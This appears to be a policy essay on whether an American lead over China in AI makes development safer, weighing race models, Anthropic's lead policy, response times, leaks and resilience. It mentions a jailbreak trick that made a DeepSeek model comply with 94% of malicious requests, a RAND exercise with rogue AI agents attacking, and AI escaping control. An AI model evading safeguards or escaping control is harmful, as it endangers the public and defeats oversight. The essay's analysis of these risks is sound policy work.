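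Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that this result depends on how much luck there is in research. In their version, a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. If two equally capable states start out completely safe and one drops all its precautions, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% at m = 1, and to more than 99% at m = 6. When m is infinite there is no luck, and the result is the same as in the original model.

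More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a state gains more by taking fewer precautions. In the main example, letting states know each other's capabilities makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When luck matters a lot, a state that learns its rival is close behind gains little from dropping its precautions, and one that learns it is far behind has less reason to take risks. Openness may do little harm even in very decisive races. With the same values and no luck, the original model's formulas give a risk of about 49% whether or not states know each other's capabilities.

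Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest judging it by how quickly and surely states expect research to progress, and in 2023 they warned against hype about the imminent arrival of transformative AI. Expectations have risen a great deal since then, so by their test the race has probably become more decisive. That would make it more dangerous and make revealing a near tie more likely to do harm.

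A state may also want to know whether its rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that raise the risk of a shared disaster as long as either keeps developing a technology, and suggest the model may also apply to the United States and China. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop before the technology passes a certain level. If they find out slowly, each waits for the other to stop first, and they may race until disaster strikes. Finding out sooner usually helps, but it can also tempt a firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Inspecting data centres could come closer to providing this kind of information than estimating who is ahead.

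### Two states deciding whether to race or pause

The models so far let a team choose any level of safety. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, from May 2026, two states have only two options. They can pause work on superintelligence, which is completely safe, or race towards it, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. The model has four variables:

- the capability gap Δ between the leader and the laggard;
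- the winner's advantage W, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- the cost of uncontrolled AI, C;
- technological uncertainty σ, which is high when nobody is sure what it takes to build superintelligence.

A state gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − W for losing safely and −C for a catastrophe. Unlike in the 2013 model, a catastrophe can be far worse than losing to the most hated rival.

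Let q be a state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and let s be 0.85, the safety of a state that races. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − exp(−(1 − s) / σ)) × q − 1.

If its rival races, the state does best to pause only when

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (exp((1 − s) / σ) − 1) × q − 1.

A longer lead lowers q for the leader and raises it for the laggard. It therefore makes the leader readier to pause and the laggard less ready. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formulas give these results:

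| Lead Δ | C at which the leader pauses if the laggard does | C at which the leader pauses even if the laggard races | C at which the laggard pauses if the leader does | Outcome if C = 2 | Outcome if C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | Both pause or both race | Both pause or both race |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | Both race | Both pause |
| 0.2 | Any | 1.4 | 3.6 | Only the leader pauses | Both pause |

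When the states are level, they can agree to pause if they trust each other, and will race if they don't. The effect of a lead depends on C, which represents how much they fear losing control. If C is 5, even a small lead makes both states pause, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does and the laggard does best to follow. If C is 2, the same small lead rules out a joint pause. The laggard prefers to race, and a leader that paused alone would have only a 38% chance of winning, so it races too. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can pause alone and still win 62% of the time. The risk of catastrophe is then about 6%, compared with 15% when both race.

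Self-interest therefore favours a pause when C is high, when winning matters less, or when the technology is more uncertain. If W falls to 0.7, level states can sustain a joint pause once C reaches 0.8 instead of 1.6. If σ doubles to 0.2, a state level with its rival will pause once C reaches 2.2 instead of 8.9, even while the rival races.

However, σ describes uncertainty about the technology, and both states in the model know exactly how far apart they are. The paper only conjectures, based on the 2013 result, that uncertainty about the gap would make a pause easier to sustain. The later work on luck makes that doubtful. The two models use the same formula for the chance of winning, with m equal to 1/σ, so the two values of σ used here correspond to m = 10 and m = 5. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness starts to help at a point between these two values of m.

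The paper also argues that C, the perceived cost of uncontrolled AI, is rising, which would bring a pause closer. It cites opinion polls, scientists' open letters and government action such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump has since revoked. Two of the paper's seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Their views might have influenced the claim that C is rising, though the formulas don't depend on them.

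### A lead that nobody spends

In these models, a lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives some of it up by working more slowly and carefully. To do that, the leader has to believe it is ahead. But the insurance argument starts from the premise that a state should not trust its own estimate of its lead.

In the earlier case, the estimated lead is 12 months but the error could be eight, which would leave only four months for safety work. If complete safety takes 12 months and enmity is at its maximum, a government that plans for the worst plausible case will choose s = 1/3, which leaves a two-in-three chance of disaster. Yet if the estimate was right, the lead would have been long enough for complete safety.

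The government could try to extend its lead by another eight months so that it could be sure of having 12. But if China responded by hiding more of its work, the largest plausible error might grow from eight months to 16, and the government would again be sure of only four. A state that tries to extend its lead whenever it doubts its estimate will never use that lead to develop AI more carefully.

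According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race of the late 1950s by credibly revealing what missiles it had. But the United States kept building missiles after learning in 1961 that it was ahead, because McNamara was guarding against what the Soviet Union might build next.

The American atomic bomb project is an even clearer case, because its rival, Germany, surrendered two months before the first bomb was tested in July 1945. Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. The team found that ignition was very unlikely, but Teller and some colleagues were still worried at the time of the test. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would be defeated. Japan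 was still fighting, so the Americans had other reasons to hurry, but they did not use their lead over Germany to slow down.

At least one AI company has said in writing when it would use a lead to slow down. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge to stop training its models if their abilities got too far ahead of its safety work. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a narrower promise about models that could replace the company's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that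 the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

This is a real rule for spending a lead, and few governments or companies have anything like it. But Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether the rule applies. Someone who thinks China could be hiding a model eight months better than anything it has released will hardly ever find clear evidence that no competitor is close. (Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.)

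The competitors in Anthropic's rule include American ones, which is a further problem for the idea that a national lead brings safety. In the 2013 model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, whatever country that team is in. American laboratories overtake one another every few months, so a company that is a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest rival. Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. With µ at 2, enmity at 1 and every capability known, it rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

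In an illustrative estimate from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. Under a common rule that maximised their joint interest, they would take 69 months. One company slowing down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on superintelligence that provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. A government that wants its national lead to make AI safer would have to add such a limit, or find another way to make its own companies slow down together.

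Some supporters of a lead say how they would use it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China partly to buy time for managing risks. They also want the government to decide in advance what level of risk from automated AI research is unacceptable. If the risk passed that level, officials would consider moving researchers and computing power into safety and other less dangerous work. A threshold like this depends on what American models can do, which the government can check, so officials could act without first settling how far behind China is. They would still have to accept the chance of losing some of the lead.

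### Whether a near tie is worse

Defenders of a margin can accept much of this and reply that a near tie would be worse. A developer may waste a 12-month lead, but a two-week lead would leave almost no time for extra care. The 2013 model supports this reply, since its safety level falls to zero when two teams are equally capable and know each other's capabilities.

In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each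 step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

That result is fragile. The experiment was designed to test whether the size of the risk and players' attitudes to risk affected their choices, and it supported neither hypothesis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked at the effect of a lead afterwards, and it was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. It also disappeared among players who had just made an unsafe choice, who were, if anything, more likely to make another when they were ahead. A leader that got ahead by taking risks might therefore keep taking them. Whether the rival had just made an unsafe choice predicted players' choices more reliably than being ahead did.

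The defender can add that it matters who wins a close race. Anthropic says that in 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. It also cites CAISI's finding that, when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Refusing harmful requests is different from keeping control of a superintelligence, and the DeepSeek model dates from 2025. But if Chinese developers are less careful, an American lead could make the outcome safer even if it never led an American laboratory to slow down.

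A lead also affects the side that is behind, and the models differ on how. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) finds that a weak or only moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in an earlier version of this work, a larger gap lowered the risk when enmity was low but raised it when enmity was high. They also found that races become more dangerous when the loser's own tests can cause a disaster, which the leader's caution would not prevent. AI tests seem likely to carry this risk.

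The defender's argument is therefore strongest against giving up the whole lead. It is a weaker reason to extend a lead of three to eight months, about what American companies have now, because a hostile laggard may take more risks as it falls further behind. Anthropic expects talks with China about safety to go best when the United States has a large advantage. In the race-or-pause model, this is true if both governments fear losing control enough. If they fear it less, a government that would have joined a pause when the two were level prefers to race once it has fallen behind.

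## Where a larger margin stops adding safety

A government that cared only about its own country's safety, and not at all about being fair to China, would still stop enlarging its margin at some point. The first few months of lead cover the errors that analysts are most likely to make, and later months cover rarer ones. Meanwhile the dangers of seeking a lead tend to grow with its size. An invented example treats both kinds of disaster as equally bad:

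| Margin | Chance of a disastrous surprise | Chance of a disaster caused by seeking the margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0% | 16% |
| 6 months | 8% | 1% | 9% |
| 12 months | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| 18 months | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| 24 months | 1% | 10% | 11% |

In this example, the country is safest with a 12-month margin. At 24 months, it faces almost no risk from surprise, but its overall risk is higher than at six months. Nobody knows the real figures, but there is evidence about how fast each kind of risk changes as the margin grows.

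### How much was enough in 1967

McNamara told his planners to assume the worst plausible case, but he also had a figure for how much destructive power was enough. His goal was "assured destruction", the ability to absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still do enough damage in return that nobody would start a war. In September 1967 he estimated that 400 weapons delivered on the Soviet Union would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200, so the Soviet Union would have had to destroy or stop more than four-fifths of them to bring the number below 400.

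Extra weapons add less and less damage. Suppose that every further 400 destroyed half of the industry still standing. Then 800 would destroy 75% of it, 1,200 about 88%, and 2,200 about 98%. The real returns probably fell faster, because planners aim at the biggest targets first. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked on such calculations in McNamara's Pentagon, called their book about it *How Much Is Enough?*

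The weapons beyond 400 were not all waste, since a first strike would have destroyed some and others would have failed. McNamara could say what the extra weapons were for, and he measured American forces against a task rather than against the size of the Soviet arsenal. Another thousand Soviet missiles mattered to this calculation only if they could destroy American weapons before launch. A state that wants to be ahead of its rival has no comparable task that it can complete.

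### Whether AI levels off too

Some of a state's goals for AI can be fully met. Once defenders have repaired the flaws that a rival's next model could find, having finished a year early is little better than having finished a month early. Nuclear deterrence may also limit how much a lead helps. If American submarines could retaliate no matter what China's AI could do, a lead of a few months would not let China conquer the United States.

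In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon defends the power of nuclear deterrence and asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare is now a real risk. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it doesn't support a larger margin. If nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, planners have no basis for claiming that a 24-month lead would protect against one where a six-month lead would not.

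A small lag may also do less harm than people fear. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) number levels of AI capability and suggest that a state might need to be at level 30 while its competitors are at level 15 to have a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to allow world domination. A lead of one level might not be enough. They cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who share Bauschard's doubt that better models bring quick military dominance, and add that slow progress in robotics limits how fast factories can make weapons such as drones. If this is right, a state needs only enough margin to avoid falling many levels behind.

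Supporters of a large lead can answer that AI research compounds, so a small lead now could become a huge one. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, wants Washington to maximise its lead over China, and cites two studies which found that leading models' capabilities have doubled about every four months since 2024. At that rate, a six-month lead means models 2.8 times as capable, a 12-month lead 8 times and a 24-month lead 64 times. If the doubling time fell to one month, a six-month lead would also mean models 64 times as capable.

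But the lead in months would not necessarily grow. If China follows the same path six months later, it stays six months behind however fast capabilities grow. The lead lengthens only if American developers move through each stage faster than Chinese developers, for instance because they have more chips. So compounding makes a stronger case for having some lead than for having a longer one. A state that wants its models to be eight times as capable as its rival's needs a 12-month lead at the present rate, but only a three-month lead if capabilities double every month.

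Researchers still disagree about how much compounding to expect. Fist and colleagues see empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much that automation would speed up AI progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if more chips and data bring diminishing returns, catching up is easier than pushing ahead. They accept that AI might escape this limit by continuing to find more efficient training methods. In that case, a state that fell behind would have less time to react, and the speed of its reaction would matter more.

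### Time to notice and time to answer

A state doesn't have to hold enough margin to cover everything a rival might ever do, because it can respond once it learns what is happening. Suppose a Chinese laboratory discovers a training method that lets it gain on American laboratories. Let g be the number of months of lead it gains each month, D the months before Washington notices, and A the months before Washington's answer takes effect and stops the gain. To avoid falling behind, the United States needs a margin of

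m = g × (D + A).

If the laboratory advances at twice the usual pace, it gains one month every month, so g is 1. At four times the usual pace, g is 3.

| | g | Months to notice (D) | Months to answer (A) | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival at twice the usual pace | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 months |
| Same, with better intelligence | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 months |
| Same, with a prepared answer too | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 months |
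| Rival at four times the usual pace | 3 | 3 | 5 | 24 months |
| Same, with better intelligence and a prepared answer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 12 months |

These numbers are invented, but they show that faster reactions can halve the margin. Faster reactions reduce it most when the rival is moving fastest, which is also when extra lead is hardest to get. The state can still subtract any lag it could recover from.

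Some of these improvements are cheap. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, wants intelligence agencies to collect and analyse more information on foreign AI, and wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) finds that the White House's AI plan is an ambitious start but leaves gaps in Washington's awareness of AI threats and its ability to respond to incidents. It recommends building up both.

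A government can notice a surprise before it understands it. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes an exercise in which people playing the president's senior security advisers had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was responsible was a key need. A government that can't tell a Chinese attack from an accident may lose weeks before it can choose a response, and those weeks count toward D.

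The formula covers a rival that pulls ahead over several months, but not one that gains a year overnight or uses a new model for an attack on the day training finishes. Against a sudden jump, the state needs either a margin as large as the jump or defences that can hold until it catches up.

### What haste costs at home

If a state gets its lead by developing AI faster, its developers have less time with each model. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's simple version of the argument, if racing makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study models at each level of capability, so they learn less about safety before reaching the next level.

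Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also use a model by Joseph Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays within the range that developers know how to handle. Tests can show when a new model is about to leave that range, but a warning is useful only if the developer can stop. A state that commits itself to staying ahead makes stopping harder, so the tests protect it less.

The first part of this argument is weaker if AI systems do most of the safety research, because faster progress in AI would then speed up that research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that fierce competition would lead companies to use most of that labour to make models stronger and fend off rivals. That might happen, though a government could require companies to use some of it for safety. Their point about politics is harder to answer, because passing laws, keeping dangerous systems away from criminals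 and reaching an agreement with China all take time, and a better model can't speed them up much.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs used to justify a race to superintelligence are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other military, then an owner who lost control of it would be at the mercy of something stronger than any army. For one system to gain such an advantage, AI would also have to improve extremely fast, leaving very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if control succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

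This is a good argument against someone like Aschenbrenner, who expected the leader in superintelligence to dominate. It is much weaker against a planner who wants an eight-month margin in case an estimate is wrong. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But China may not be able to tell which of the two the United States is doing.

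### What a frightened rival might do

Katzke and Futerman argue that the external danger is hard to escape whether or not China can steal American research. If it can, the United States will not gain much of a lead. If it can't, it may attack the project before the United States gains a decisive advantage. They see only three reasons it might not attack. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no need to race it. The United States might hide the project, but its data centres, power use and staff would probably reveal it. Or China might think it could still win, but only if the race were close, which would leave no safety buffer.

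The dilemma leaves out some middle cases, such as a China that steals some secrets and lags by several months. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, though players don't risk losing real cities. Rendall and colleagues take the danger seriously but give several reasons to doubt it. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over apparently harmless research. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that a race could escalate a crisis into war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

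If Katzke and Futerman are right that a rival holds back while it believes it can catch up, the risk of attack depends on the size of the lead. China can reasonably hope to close a six-month gap, but it would have much less hope of closing a two-year one if the technology were accelerating rapidly. The months that a planner adds to guard against the rarest errors may therefore be the most likely to provoke an attack.

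Some strategists think the fear of sabotage will limit any lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which a state that gets close to superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates their prediction from their recommendation. They predict that such threats will keep the United States from building superintelligence alone, and they recommend that both countries advance slowly and safely together under the same threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in this, mainly as a way to gain time. But as companies protect their data centres better, hacking and covert sabotage may stop working, leaving missiles as the only threat. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training its most advanced model there.

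Both critiques of racing also describe the choice as a game between two states. The payoffs to one of the states are:

| | Both hold back | It races alone | Its rival races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, after their objections | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

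With the first set of numbers, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. With the second set, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a state that took these numbers at face value should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude from the second set that racing is no longer the dominant choice, which is true only in the narrow sense that racing is no longer strictly better in both cases. They also argue that cooperation has large benefits of its own, which would break the tie, and warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

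Katzke and Futerman's numbers favour restraint, because a state that races alone ends up far worse off than if both had held back. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back if p is above one in nine. That condition seems easy to meet, but a planner who uses maximin will still race, because the worst result of racing is 1 and the worst result of holding back is 0. To hold back, such a planner would need inspections that rule out a secret Chinese project, not just make one unlikely.

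In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, with equally bad results. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state which puts its own survival first would build. The answer changes if rushing raises the American risk of losing control above 20%, or if an agreement with inspections cuts the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a rival is less likely to do so if the state holds back.

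### Leads that leak

A lead protects the leader only while the rival lacks what the leader has. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, on which a developer at the top level could withstand a determined effort by a powerful state. They report that people generally placed AI companies at level two or three in 2025, and that no fix would get them to level four or five within a few months.

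Suppose China would need 12 months to develop a new American capability by itself, but has a 10% chance each month of stealing or copying it. The United States would then have the capability to itself for about seven months on average. Doubling the lead to 24 months would raise this to only about nine. Keeping the 12-month lead but halving the monthly risk to 5% would also raise it to about nine, without making anyone develop AI faster. As long as leaks are common, better security may be the easiest way to extend the lead.

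Tight security also has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman warn that cutting a project off from the internet and watching its staff closely could drive away talented researchers. Putting everything in one guarded place would also make the project easier to destroy in a single attack. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb in wartime secrecy, leaked to the Soviet Union.

A company can prevent distillation by keeping a model to itself, but then it loses the income and its customers lose the benefits. Once it releases a model's weights, it can't take them back. The best open-weight models are currently Chinese, though, so leaks through open weights mostly help the United States. American developers can study these models, which makes the United States less likely to fall behind for good.

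Theft also doesn't always eliminate a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a thief needs chips to run the stolen model and enough skill to use and improve it. A country with far more computing power could run many more copies and so keep some of its advantage after a theft. Keeping a newer model in reserve does not protect that part of the lead, because it comes from chips.

### Cheaper insurance

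A state can also prepare to do less badly when it is surprised. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) recall that American leaders could see many of the trends behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but had mostly failed to plan for the most difficult results. They want leaders to debate AI strategies with humility, be ready to change their plans, prepare for hard trade-offs, and take practical steps now to reduce risks and "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness".

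Most of this advice is about being ready, whoever turns out to be ahead. The last item concerns competition, but a country can become more competitive without aiming for any particular lead. Chorev and Predd take assuming the worst to mean having a plan for it. Someone who follows their advice could reasonably spend the next dollar on a crisis plan instead of on extending the lead by another month.

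Such plans need time. According to RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, its researchers commonly find that governments must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. The researchers also look for "no regret" investments, which would benefit a society even if a new risk never appeared. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe one of a series of rehearsals in which participants face a sudden AI crisis, with a simulated national security adviser leading the discussion. These rehearsals can shorten the time it takes to respond, at very little cost, and give China little reason to feel threatened.

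Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, go further and make resilience the main strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. Their strategy doesn't aim to win the race or slow it down. They took the idea from developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable, and it resembles McNamara's task of surviving an attack with enough weapons left. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as a core part of competing, so a government can adopt it without giving up the contest.

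If such measures halved the chance of a disastrous surprise in the opening example, a six-month margin would leave a total risk of 5%, compared with 7% for the best margin without them. Defences also protect against threats unrelated to China, including criminals and an American system that escapes control.

Resilience can't replace the whole margin. Backup power stations and patched software would not help much against a superintelligence that could find every American submarine. Countering AI-enabled weapons probably takes AI nearly as good as the enemy's, so a country that chose resilience would still have to stay close to the frontier. Resilience is most useful against moderate surprises, such as a rival that turns out to be six months further along in hacking, and those are also the most likely errors in today's estimates.

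### A test for any proposed margin

Anyone who proposes a margin as insurance should be able to say which error it covers, what its drawbacks are and what would make them stop extending it. They should explain where their estimate of the error comes from, such as the record of past estimates or an assumption about how long a breakthrough could stay hidden. The drawbacks they consider should include haste, the rival's reaction and the chance that leaks erase the lead. To know when to stop, they have to compare one more month of lead with the best other use of the same effort.

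The aim of a lead "as large as possible", which Sullivan set for certain technologies and McGuire now sets for AI, does badly on this test because it doesn't specify an error that the lead should cover. Nobody can therefore check whether six months is already enough. A generous reader could take "possible" to include the costs, as Sullivan did in practice, but then the phrase means only "as large as is worth having", and officials still have to work out how large that is. The aim also has no stopping point, so officials could use it to justify another month of lead even when better locks or defences would add more safety.

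Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead is better because it is specific enough to be judged too high. Twelve months would more than cover the eight-month error in the earlier hypothetical. It would also be enough if China could advance at four times the usual pace, provided that Washington noticed within a month and responded within another three. A cautious planner could defend these assumptions, though they are demanding. A 24-month lead would be necessary if China moved at that same pace and Washington took three months to notice and another five to respond. But Washington could then get the same protection from a 12-month lead by reacting faster, which would probably be easier than gaining another year on China.

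Anthropic's proposed chip controls and curbs on distillation would not rush American developers, but China would have more to fear as the lead approached two years. Anthropic's range has an upper end, but the company also hopes to lock in the lead and doesn't say what would allow the United States to accept a smaller one. A government that adopted the 12-month figure could add such a condition. For example, it might accept eight months once its testers and intelligence agencies had shown, over several Chinese releases, that they could detect a jump in capability within weeks.
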